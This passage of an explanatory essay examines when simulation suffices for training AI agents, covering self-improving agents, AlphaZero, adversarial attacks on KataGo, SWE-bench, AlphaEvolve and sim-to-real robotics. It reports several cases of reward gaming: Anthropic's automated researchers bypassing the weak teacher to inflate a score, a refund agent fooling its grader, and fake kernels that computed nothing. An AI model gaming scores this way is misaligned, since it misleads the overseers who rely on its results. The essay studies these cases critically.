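The models' judgements of their own moves are better documented, with data from 116,117 steps. In five games, they were right 82 to 88 per cent of the time about whether a move had earned a reward, partly because many moves earned nothing. In Trust Evolution, where a player cooperates with or cheats an opponent whose strategy is hidden, they were right 67 per cent of the time. On the chess puzzle they were right 50 per cent of the time, and in more than a third of all steps they expected a reward they didn't get.

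Shi and colleagues then asked whether models that judged their moves well improved more. The correlation between how accurately a model judged moves in one stretch of practice and how much it gained at the next test was −0.01. They conclude that recognising good moves isn't enough, because the model must also use that knowledge when it plays. The examples support this conclusion, but the correlation adds little evidence for it, because each test was only three games and the change from one test to the next is so noisy that it could hide a real relationship.

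They also trained the weights of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on its own practice. In the training examples, they kept the moves that the model had scored highly and dropped or corrected the others. After each of 19 rounds, the model took the strict tests without any notes.

| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Trust Evolution | 0 | 8.7 on average, 30 at best |
| Chess puzzle | 0 | 0.07 in the last round, mostly 0 before |
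| Snake | 0 | 1 in three rounds, 0 at the end |
| Minesweeper, Nullify, Tetris | 0 | 0 throughout |
| Plants vs. Zombies | 23 | 6 in every round |

The drop in Plants vs. Zombies is the most worrying result. The score was identical in all 19 rounds, which suggests that the model got stuck in one bad way of playing. Shi and colleagues name poor self-grading and the difference between practice and test as possible causes, but they haven't separated their effects.

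### Improving without being told at what

People still chose the games in *S3Gym*. *Aspire* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, removed that help too, giving agents only a vague goal such as becoming a better physicist. Each agent had to decide what the goal meant, find or write training data, choose a way of improving and build tests to track its progress. It could retrain a model's weights or change the model's harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. The researchers then tested the result on 520 hidden items that experts had written for six such goals.

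The agents ran the loop from start to finish without trouble, but retraining rarely produced gains, and further training sometimes erased them. The best harness an agent developed was still worse than Qwen-Agent, an existing harness built by engineers. The agents often trained on data that didn't fit the goal and relied on their own narrow tests, so improvements on those tests didn't carry over to the hidden items.

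This is a sim-to-real gap, but here the agent built the simulator. An agent that handles refunds, told to get better at customer service, might write a quiz on the return rules, raise its score from 70 to 95 per cent, and be no better at dealing with an angry customer.

*RSI-Env* (2026) had somewhat better results with a similarly open goal. Without any feedback from the benchmarks, an agent changed its harness and raised its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 65.2 to 73.2 per cent. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, its score rose from 53.3 to 56.7 per cent, which is one more problem out of 30. But its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell to 77.2 per cent. Another run, with the goal of improving knowledge, scored 88.0 per cent on SimpleQA but dropped to 53.0 per cent on GPQA Diamond.

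Feedback from a benchmark often helped. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, the agent solved 18.0 per cent of tasks at least once in three tries when it received feedback, compared with 9.0 per cent under the open goal. SimpleQA was an exception, where the agent scored only 65.6 with feedback.

Part of the difficulty may be choosing which changes to keep. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) followed agents that updated their own notes and skills while working with public trading data. The agents proposed some updates that would have helped considerably on unseen cases, but the ones they adopted consistently did less well. A loop with this problem needs a better way to test its updates more than it needs new ones.

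### Lessons that depend on the order of the tasks

Accurate grades don't guarantee useful lessons either. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write notes after each task and read them before later ones, while the model's weights stay fixed. People wrote all the tasks, and the researchers told the note-writing model whether each attempt had succeeded, so the setting was easier than a fully self-graded loop.

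Ye and colleagues tested two established methods. Agent Workflow Memory records step-by-step procedures from successful attempts, while ReasoningBank also draws general lessons from failures. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, did the tasks and wrote the notes. The tasks came from three web-browsing benchmarks, and the researchers ran each experiment three times. They also put WebArena's 812 tasks in random order.

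| Success rate on WebArena (%) | Usual order | First random order |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without notes | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1 | 49.1 |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3 | 49.8 |

In the usual order, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Over the random orders, it lost 4.5 points on average. The usual order starts with easy tasks. The agent without notes solved about 75 per cent of the first tasks and under 40 per cent of those after number 150. An agent can therefore collect sound notes on simple tasks before it meets hard ones, which it can't count on with requests from real users.

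The notes also seemed to make results less predictable. On tasks on the programming site GitLab, the gap between the best and worst of three runs grew from 4.4 to 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Across 24 comparisons, the spread between runs rose in 17, fell in 5 and stayed the same in 2. This evidence is only suggestive, because three runs give a rough estimate of spread and both methods share the same baseline runs. A plausible cause is that an early accident can end up in the notes and affect every later task.

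In one such accident, a task asked for the distance between two places on a map site. When the site didn't load, the agent used the haversine formula, which gives the straight-line distance over the Earth's surface, and occasionally the result was close enough to count as correct. The agent recorded the trick as a lesson. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent used the formula later, even though the task called for the site's route planner.

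Other notes recommended things the agent couldn't do, such as calling a website's programming interface when it had only a browser. In another task, a user who ground their teeth asked to see something that might help. The right response was to find a mouth guard in the online shop. The agent failed the task by advising the user to see a dentist, then wrote a note about gathering patient details before giving medical guidance.

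Ye and colleagues tried to prevent such notes by giving the note-writing model the full grading criteria, the browser's error messages and a clearer description of what the agent could do. In the first random order, these changes raised ReasoningBank's success rate from 49.8 to 52.7 per cent, still below the 54.8 per cent achieved without notes. Over both random orders, they recovered 31 per cent of the loss from using notes.

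These results cover two methods and mostly one model. The original ReasoningBank study reported a rise from 46.7 to 53.9 per cent on WebArena with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so notes may help more when the agent starts out weaker. Notes are also easy to inspect and delete. When a loop instead trains the model's weights on a shortcut that worked by luck, it leaves no readable record, such as a note about the haversine formula.

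### AI research on small models

AI companies would like their systems to improve AI. Full-scale training runs cost too much for an agent to test hundreds of ideas with them, so it tries the ideas on small models and scores the results with benchmarks. These small experiments simulate the full-scale work, and a method that scores well in them may not work on a large model.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is a typical set-up. It gives an agent 10 hours on a single graphics chip to raise a small model's score on one benchmark, such as Qwen3-4B's score on AIME. The work resembles post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. But a company has to make an assistant good at many things, so a method that raises one score by damaging other abilities would be a poor choice for a real product.

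In 2026, Anthropic tested this kind of transfer with what it called automated alignment researchers. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (score with weak labels − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

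A value of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would with good labels. Two human researchers spent a week adapting known methods and reached 0.23. After five more days, the agents reached 0.97.

The agents' best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics data and 0.47 on coding, both above the human result of 0.23 in the original setting. But when Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. This single attempt doesn't show that such methods generally fail at scale, but it does show that the score of 0.97 was a poor predictor of how the method would perform on a commercial model.

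Some of the agents also took shortcuts. On maths problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. This raised the score without solving the problem of learning from a weak teacher. The human researchers could recognise the trick because they knew what the score was supposed to measure.

Weak-to-strong supervision is convenient to automate because a single number measures success, but most research questions have no such number. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes two case studies based on unpublished research for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 received the research questions and did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Repeating one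 case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish how often agents fail at such work, and the original researchers may have favoured their own approach. But they drew on knowledge of the field that no benchmark score contained, and they could hardly provide such judgements thousands of times for a training loop.

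## Domains where simulation is enough

The rules of chess determine who wins, so a chess program can play itself millions of times, score every game correctly without an expert, and go on to beat the world's strongest players. Training in simulation has also worked well for proving theorems, writing software, assigning jobs to computers and making robots walk. These tasks have features that refund conversations mostly lack.

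### Five conditions

Simulation is likely to be enough if a task meets five conditions. Each condition rules out a different reason a system might do well in simulation but badly in real use.

1. *Known rules.* People know the environment's rules exactly, and a program can run them. The transition error is then zero, so no error can grow over a long task. A chess program is as accurate about the eightieth move as about the first.
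2. *Built-in reactions.* The rules cover every way that others can respond. A chess opponent must choose a legal move, and the program can consider all of them. This blocks the failures of historical records, which can't react at all, and of simulated customers, who react too politely. A task also meets the condition if nothing in it reacts.
3. *Coverage.* Practice includes the kinds of situation that the system will meet in use. Without coverage, a system can train in a perfect simulator and still fail in positions it has never seen.
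4. *Checkable success.* A program can check the result that people actually want. Checkmate is the whole aim of chess, while a correct refund database is only part of good service. This condition stops the loop from rewarding a flawed substitute.
5. *Corrective feedback.* While it works, the system sees the effects of its actions and can correct leftover errors before they build up.

Corrective feedback can make up for a lot of simulator error. Suppose a simulator slightly misjudges a robot's motors, so the real robot drifts 1 centimetre to the left with each step. If the robot never checks its position, it is a metre off course after 100 steps. With the same simulator, if the robot measures its drift at every step and corrects half of it, the drift settles at 2 centimetres, where each 1-centimetre correction cancels the new error. This works only when the error can be detected and undone,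 and a shop that refunds the wrong person may be unable to do either.

### Games with exact rules

DeepMind's AlphaZero had an exact simulator. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but no human games or advice. A separate copy learned each game in the following way:

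1. A neural network looks at the position. It gives each possible move a probability, p, and predicts the result of the game, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.
2. Before each move, the program looks ahead 800 times from the current position, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet explored much. The share of look-aheads spent on each move gives an improved set of probabilities, π.
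3. The program picks a move using these improved probabilities and continues until the game ends. The rules then give the true result, z.
4. The update changes the network's weights, θ, to reduce (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term of this formula brings the predicted result closer to the true one. If the network predicted 0.4 and the program lost, the squared error is 1.4², or 1.96. The second term brings the network's move probabilities closer to those from the search, and the third keeps the weights small.

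The chess version of AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate them. It overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours. The shogi version overtook the champion program Elmo in less than two hours. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo. It had trained only by playing itself, but these unfamiliar opponents had to follow the same rules it had trained under.

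Self-play can also succeed against people when each player sees only part of the game. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for one such online strategy game. Their simulator can run more than 40 million frames a second on one graphics chip, and the reward depended only on winning or losing. After seven days of training on four chips, the agent played on the public one-on-one ladder for two months and came first in all ten weekly standings. It also beat the two strongest human players, 189–67 and 32–18. The second match had only 50 games, so the agent's true winning rate against that player could be anywhere from about 51 to 77 per cent, but the ladder results make a lucky streak very unlikely.

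### How amateurs can beat superhuman Go programs

Go has exact rules and a clear winner, yet an amateur can beat programs that are far stronger than any professional. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learned by self-play. The researchers trained an adversary program by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned to build a small group of stones, let KataGo surround it, and then surround KataGo's ring from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not detect the threat.

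According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, this "cyclic" attack beats KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games at superhuman settings, and an amateur can copy it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to win with it without a computer's help. Giving KataGo more look-aheads per move doesn't reliably stop the attack. The adversary can still win when KataGo makes 10 million per move, although 64 are enough for superhuman play.

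KataGo's simulator implemented the rules correctly, so the problem was that training didn't cover enough of the possible positions. There are about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal Go positions, and AlphaZero's 21 million training games of Go contained only a few billion. Self-play mostly reaches positions that arise when a strong player plays a copy of itself. If neither copy has learned to attack with a ring of stones, the attack won't appear in training and the system won't learn to defend against it.

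Can more practice close the gap? Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- *Practice on known attacks.* KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from cyclic positions. The defended program never lost to the original adversary. But when the researchers trained that adversary further against the defended program, its win rate rose from 0 to 92 per cent, using only 8 per cent as much computing as the defence.
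- *Repeated attack and defence.* The researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. A newly trained adversary still beat the final version in 81 per cent of games, with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing.
- *A different network.* The researchers replaced KataGo's usual network with a vision transformer, which combines information from distant parts of the board more easily. Cyclic attacks beat that too.

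KataGo's developers later added positions from the newer attacks to its training. The May 2024 version still lost 56 per cent of its games to another cyclic adversary, even with 65,536 look-aheads per move. The defences did make the attacks less reliable and often harder to find when the program searched further. KataGo's developer explains in a comment on the article *Beyond the Board* that there are combinatorially many different cyclic situations, so an adversary can settle on almost any of them.

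A more recent design got better results, but on a weaker test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed transformer layers with the usual kind. This reduced what they call the attack probability from 70.4 to 23.9 per cent, measured on 24 existing games by the original adversary. The earlier defences also worked against old attacks but failed against newly trained ones, so the mixed network needs to be tested against a newly trained attack too.

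A shop could face a similar problem. A refund agent that handles 99.9 per cent of ordinary cases correctly may still have a rare weakness, and one fraudster who finds it can use it every day and tell others.

### Proofs that a program can check

A Go program has to play its move without knowing whether it is a mistake, but a system that proves theorems can check its work before anyone relies on it. It can do this by writing its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that is precise enough for a program to verify every step. If a model writes a false step, Lean rejects the proof and the model can try again.

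This makes rare successes very useful. Over hundreds of attempts, a model is likely to find even an improbable way to pass, which is how the refund agent found the phrase that fooled its grader. Here, however, an attempt that passes is a valid proof, so developers can safely train the model on it and users can keep it.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this may write a formula that differs from the theorem they had in mind. A statement may also include contradictory assumptions, such as that a number is both above 5 and below 3, and any conclusion then follows. A training loop that generates its own statements could give many easy rewards this way, so someone has to check the statements.

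Timothy Lee of the newsletter Understanding AI notes that language models struggled with basic arithmetic four years ago, but in 2026 solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics. He gives Lean much of the credit. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, but according to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Lean therefore can't directly account for all of this progress, and mathematicians still have to check the remaining results by reading them.

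### Code that passes its tests

Programming languages have exact rules too. A training loop can run the code a model writes with the same software that will run the finished program, then test what it does.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects, works like many of these training environments. According to Epoch AI, a model receives a description of the problem and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a patch. The patch has to pass two sets of tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests check that the problem is fixed, and "pass-to-pass" tests check that everything else still works.

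Suppose the shop's software refunds postage twice when a customer returns two items. The fail-to-pass test returns two items and checks that postage is refunded once. The pass-to-pass tests cover single-item returns and cancelled orders. A patch that adds a special rule for exactly two items passes all these tests, even if the software still refunds postage three times for a three-item return.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often passing the tests is enough for a pull request (PR), a proposed change to a project's code, to be merged, or accepted. Four experienced developers who maintain scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Their reasons included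 poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the actual problem, according to daily.dev's summary, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*.

Because maintainers can be inconsistent, METR also had them review human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and it adjusted the figure of one half accordingly. But the AI agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human developer would, and METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The lack of revision does match a training loop that scores patches only by these tests, and such a loop rewards the unacceptable half as much as the rest.

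Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its models often failed to solve, and reported in February 2026 that at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 make up more than 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, which now rates the benchmark as flawed, had earlier estimated that only 5 to 10 per cent of the problems were flawed, partly because maintainers had accepted the original fixes. An accepted fix shows that a problem can be solved, but the tests may still reject other correct solutions.

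A test might, for example, require the error message "Invalid quantity" when the description asks only for an error. A model that writes "Quantity must be positive" gets no reward. After enough practice, it may learn to guess what test writers usually expect, which raises its score without improving its code. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so high scores may partly reflect memorization.

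Even so, coding agents have changed how programmers work. Tests don't have to be perfect for training to help, as long as better code usually gets a higher reward. Developers can review a patch before using it, and a faulty patch they reject wastes some of their time but doesn't damage the program.

### Scheduling Google's data centres

Google has used simulation to improve a system that assigns jobs to its computers. The improvement came from AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write programs and automatic scoring to choose between them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two main parts. A generator has a language model modify some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the new versions.

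Google's scheduler, Borg, has to decide which machine should run each job. If a machine has run out of memory, nobody can use its remaining processors, which engineers call stranded resources. AlphaEvolve searched for a better formula for choosing a machine. The one it found, given in the white paper *AlphaEvolve*, is short:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job would use, and m is the same for memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes. On a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5, and the score is −3. On a machine with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free, c is 0.5 and m is 0.1, so the score is −5.8. Borg ranks the first machine higher, since its free processors and memory would stay in the same proportion as before. The second machine would have plenty of memory left but few processors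 to use it.

The simulator replayed historical records of jobs and capacity. Replay is sound here, as it is for Amazon's stock control, because people submit much the same jobs whichever machine runs them. Google then tested the formula on recent data that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and introduced it across all its data centres. Later measurements confirmed the simulated gain, and the formula recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources. By May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

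This is good evidence of transfer, though it comes from the company itself, and the white paper doesn't give the simulated figure alongside the real one. The design also limited what could go wrong. Borg first finds the machines that can run the job, and the formula only ranks those machines, so a bad formula could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine without enough memory.

Google used a similar restriction when AlphaEvolve worked on the kernels used to train its Gemini models. Sakana's system had been free to write whole kernels, including fake ones that calculated nothing. AlphaEvolve could change only how the kernel divides a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces, so every version still did the calculation. Google timed each version on real chips and held back half the matrix shapes for a final test. The kernel became 23 per cent faster on average, which cut Gemini's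 training time by 1 per cent.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists later uses, including delivery routes for the company FM Logistic that are 10.4 per cent more efficient than its previous ones. But people still have to define a good score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the rewards before the system produced valid solutions. The software company JetBrains, quoted by InfoQ (2026), says engineers still choose the benchmark, review the results and decide what to release.

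### Teaching robots to walk

Walking robots don't have an exact simulator, because nobody knows the precise friction of every floor or the strength of every motor. In arg min's *Reticulating Splines*, a blog post for a graduate course on feedback and learning, Benjamin Recht describes the most popular answer to this problem. He calls it domain adaptation, though most roboticists call it domain randomisation. In a typical version:

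1. Engineers list the physical quantities they are unsure of, such as friction, weight, motor strength and the delay before a motor responds. They choose a plausible range for each.
2. At the start of each simulated run, the program draws a random value from every range.
3. The robot tries to walk without being told the values. Its reward depends on how well it moves at the requested speed and stays upright.
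4. The update makes the policy better on average over many runs with different values.
5. Engineers put the finished policy into the real robot, hoping that reality falls somewhere within the ranges.

Let φ stand for one set of physical values and P for the distribution that the program draws them from. Training then looks for the policy p that maximises

E[J_sim(p, φ)], with φ drawn from P

Suppose friction could be 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. A robot with a fast gait stays upright in 50, 80 and 99 per cent of runs at these values, and one with a more careful gait in 90, 92 and 93 per cent. If engineers set friction to 0.8 in the simulation, training favours the fast gait. If they use all three values equally often, the fast gait averages 76 per cent and the careful gait 92 per cent, so training favours the careful gait. A walking robot also gets feedback from its sensors many times a second, so it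 can adjust its next step when a foot slips.

Training in simulation can work very well for teaching robots to walk. Lee reports that the robotics company Figure collected what it called years' worth of simulated practice in a few hours. Figure said its real robot could then walk without any changes to the trained model.

The ranges are still guesses, and Recht asks what the right distribution of friction would be. Drawing each quantity independently can also hide dangerous combinations. Suppose heavy loads and weak batteries each occur in 10 per cent of simulated runs. They occur together in only 1 per cent, so a policy that falls only in that case looks 99 per cent safe. But carrying heavy loads drains the battery, so the two may coincide far more often in real use. Engineers can use the simulator to search for the hardest combinations, though training for the worst case tends to make a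 policy overcautious.

### How accurate does a simulator have to be?

Recht says nobody knows in advance whether a simple model will be enough. Engineers expect a very simple one to work if the system can act quickly and strongly enough, but they can't calculate the speed and strength required without trying it. He mentions a study of self-driving cars in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car's movement worked as well as a more detailed one. More realism doesn't always improve the result, because feedback can correct many of the errors that the extra detail would remove.

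Two systems that look almost identical can behave very differently once a controller acts on them. Recht writes that a model "needs to be perfect in exactly the right places", and that engineers usually can't know beforehand which places those are.

Measuring the real robot doesn't always settle the matter either. Suppose x is how far a robot leans and u is the push from its motors, with

x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t and u_t = k x_t

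Engineers choose k and want to find a and b. Together the equations give x_{t+1} = (a + bk) x_t, so engineers can learn only the sum a + bk from recordings made with one value of k, however much data they collect. With k = −0.5, a robot with a = 1 and b = 1 halves its lean at every step, and so does a robot with a = 1.2 and b = 1.4. But if the engineers switch to k = −1.9, the first robot's lean shrinks by 10 per cent at each step, while the second's grows by 46 per cent, swinging from side to side until the robot falls.

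This is the same problem that historical records have, in a system with only two unknown numbers. Engineers can reduce it by trying different controllers on the real robot and using the measurements to correct the simulator.

### Walking, hammering and office work

Simulation has been much less successful for tasks in which a robot handles objects. Lee compares walking with researchers' attempt to teach a robot to hammer a nail in simulation. Brian Machado, who runs Bracket Bot, explained the difference by saying "the floor doesn't do anything". A hammer moves in the hand, and the simulator has to model the forces and friction between them accurately. If the model is slightly off, the robot may learn a technique that works only in the simulator. Ropes, balloons and half-full wine glasses are difficult for the same reason.

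Lee argues that most office work, like hammering, is hard to simulate, because office work involves other people, who are even harder to simulate than a hammer. He therefore doubts that AI agents will take over finance, law or architecture in 2027 as quickly as they took over much of programming in 2026.

His comparison fits the five conditions fairly well, although any such scoring involves judgement.

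| Task | Known rules | Built-in reactions | Coverage | Checkable success | Corrective feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Proofs in Lean | Yes | Nothing reacts | Partly | If the statement is right | Yes |
| Code with tests | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Data-centre scheduling | Yes | Nearly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Walking | Roughly | Mostly | With randomisation | Yes | Yes |
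| Hammering | Poorly | Poorly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Refund conversations | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |

We can check with a camera whether a nail is in, but a checkable goal isn't enough to train a robot to hammer in simulation when the simulator gets the physics of each blow wrong. Simulators also get the physics of walking partly wrong, but a robot can recover from a bad step more easily than it can straighten a bent nail.

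Lee has to explain a large improvement on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of office tasks in fields such as mechanical engineering, social work and real estate. A model receives documents describing a task and produces a new document. For example, it might have to list the likely errors in a spreadsheet of purchase orders. The score is the share of tasks on which expert graders judge the model's work to be at least as good as a human professional's. Lee reports that the best model scored 47.6 per cent when OpenAI released the benchmark in 2025, and that the best models scored more than 85 per cent a year later.

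That is a rapid rise on work that has no exact rules and that no program can definitively judge. It suggests that models can improve at office tasks without a simulator as exact as a chess program, perhaps by learning from expert examples and graders. This result doesn't fit a strong version of Lee's argument, in which office skills must improve slowly because offices are hard to simulate.

But GDPval leaves out most of what Lee considers difficult. The model gets a full description of the task and is finished once it hands over the document. An employee checking purchase orders might find an order for 1,000 chairs and phone the supplier to ask if it should be 100. The supplier might say that a colleague approved it, and the colleague might be defensive. The employee would have to decide whom to believe and how hard to press. A model can write an excellent list of suspicious orders without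 being able to do any of this.

Programming is also a problem for Lee's argument. Software engineers deal with colleagues and customers too, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected half the patches that passed the tests, yet coding agents still changed the profession. They did so largely by taking over the part of the job that a computer can run and check, while people kept the rest. Other professions could change in the same way if they contain enough work that can be separated from the conversations around it. The improvement on GDPval suggests that many of them contain at least some such work.

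Simulating people can also help, since CollabLLM learned to ask useful questions by practicing with a language model that played the user. Lee is probably right that agents will learn the conversational parts of office work more slowly, but GDPval can't measure how much more slowly. A better test would let the agent phone a real supplier.

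## Bringing real data back into the loop

Live data are observations of how the real environment responds to the system's own actions, such as what a real supplier says when an agent phones. They are expensive, so developers use them sparingly. Some use a few real measurements to correct the simulator, then continue training in it. Others train in simulation first and finish in the real environment. A few companies train continuously on what their users do, which requires by far the most real data.

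### Correcting the simulator

Engineers who don't know a robot's exact physics can train it on a range of guesses, but they can also measure. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, did this for Swift, a racing drone that finds its way with an onboard camera and motion sensors:

1. They trained a policy for 100 million steps in a physics simulator, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.
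2. The policy flew the real drone around the track in three runs, about 50 seconds of flight in all. A motion-capture system measured the drone's true position, while the drone recorded its own estimates.
3. The researchers fitted two corrections to these records. For the physics, a program finds the five recorded moments most similar to the simulated one and adds their average error in acceleration. For the sensors, whose errors differ from run to run, it draws random errors that drift in the same way as the real ones.
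4. The policy trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator.

Swift then raced three human champions and won 15 of 25 races. It also flew the fastest race, by half a second. This puts it at the champions' level but doesn't show that it was better, since an evenly matched racer would win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five.

The corrections seem to have been essential. When Kaufmann and colleagues added realistic sensor errors or aerodynamics to a simple simulator, rival methods without the corrections could not complete a single lap. One of these methods had trained on randomised physics. The comparison was partly unfair, as the researchers point out, because only Swift had used real flight data. When the rivals received the same model of the sensor errors, they improved, but only Swift completed the track reliably. (These comparisons also took place in simulation.)

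A correction fitted to one policy's flights may be wrong for the next policy, which flies differently. The researchers therefore measured the errors again with the improved policy and retrained it. Its simulated lap time changed by only 0.02 seconds, so one round of correction was enough here. But all the measurements came from the track where Swift raced, and the system can fail if the lighting changes.

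Fifty seconds of real data helped a lot because the simulator's errors are similar at similar moments in flight. Conversations are less regular, so the refund shop would learn little about its next annoyed customer from a 50-second recording of the last one. Correcting a simulated customer therefore takes far more real data.

Robots have since achieved good results with little or no training in the real world. The method in *Squint* (2026) succeeded in 96.1 per cent of attempts at eight tasks in simulation and in 91.3 per cent of 80 real trials. The sim-to-real gap was about 5 points, though with 80 trials the true gap could be from zero to about 11. In *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026), a policy trained only in simulation adjusts the actions of an existing robot model, and it raised the average success rate on five real tasks from 42 to 76 per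 cent.

Some of these tasks involve handling objects, which simulators model less accurately than walking. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) started simulated practice from many different positions, such as with a table leg already half inserted in its hole. The policies transferred to a real robot and kept retrying after mistakes, though the researchers claim only "non-trivial success rates".

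Real trials can also reveal exploitation. *ReinforceGen* (2025) starts from 10 human demonstrations on a real robot, replays them in simulation and trains there. Its full method succeeded in 14 of 20 real trials, 2.8 times the rate of a system that only imitated demonstrations. A version without one part of the training became almost perfect at the grasping stage in simulation, but its grasps made the next stage much harder. That version also succeeded less often than the full method on the real robot.

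### Simulation first, reality last

To correct a simulator, engineers must work out what is wrong with it. They can skip this step by finishing the policy's training in the real environment, where the policy can adapt to differences that nobody has identified.

In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) measured how much simulated practice helps when real data are scarce. Their cheap 3D-printed arm had to move a chess king between two named squares, such as e4 and a5. A grasp that is a few millimetres off topples the piece, and the arm itself bends by up to 2 centimetres. They trained two copies of a general-purpose robot model that turns images and instructions into movements. One copy first learned from 10,000 simulated demonstrations by a program that imitates a human operator's errors and corrections. Both copies then learned from a person's real demonstrations.

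| Real demonstrations | Successes in 25 real trials, with simulated training | Successes in 25 real trials, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7 | 0 |
| 128 | 18 | 2 |
| 256 | 14 to 17 | 5 to 10 |

(The ranges in the last row come from different lengths of training.) With 128 demonstrations, the difference is far too large to be luck. The 95 per cent intervals are 52 to 86 per cent with simulated training and 2 to 25 per cent without it. Doubling the demonstrations to 256 probably didn't make the first copy slightly worse, but 25 trials are too few to tell. The study covers one task, with a single training run per setting. The copy with simulated training also had much more training in total, though the comparison is fair if the developer is limited by the number of real demonstrations.

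Kripner and Straka also found that developers can't replace trials with a measure of how well a policy predicts recorded movements. In one series of simulated training runs, the usual measure of prediction error was lowest at a point when the policy never succeeded. Its success rate later rose to 10 per cent, while the error more than doubled.

Two other systems use reinforcement learning for the real-world stage. *TwinBridge* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) built simulated copies of five laboratory tasks, trained policies in them and then refined those policies on the real robot with human help. The policies averaged 98 per cent success after at most 25 minutes of real interaction per task. *TwinRL* (2026) reports nearly 100 per cent success on four tasks after about 20 minutes.

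The gains are sometimes smaller. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), adding reinforcement learning in simulation to a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations raised the real-world success rate from 32.5 to 42.5 per cent on a task of fitting a square peg into a hole 2.5 millimetres wider. Real data also matter a great deal. When *SimLauncher* (2025) removed parts of its method one at a time on a pick-and-place task, performance fell most without the demonstrations recorded on the real robot. In *Pre-training Visual Dexterity in Simulation* (2026), a robot trained in simulation still needed one to two hours of real demonstrations for each task, but it got further on all five tasks than a robot trained on the same demonstrations alone.

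DreamGym's web agents showed the same pattern when they spent a short period in the original environment after practicing in simulation. The refund shop could begin its real stage by having the agent draft replies for clerks to approve or correct. Their corrections would show where simulated customers had taught the agent bad habits, before those habits cost the shop money.

### How Cursor trains on its users

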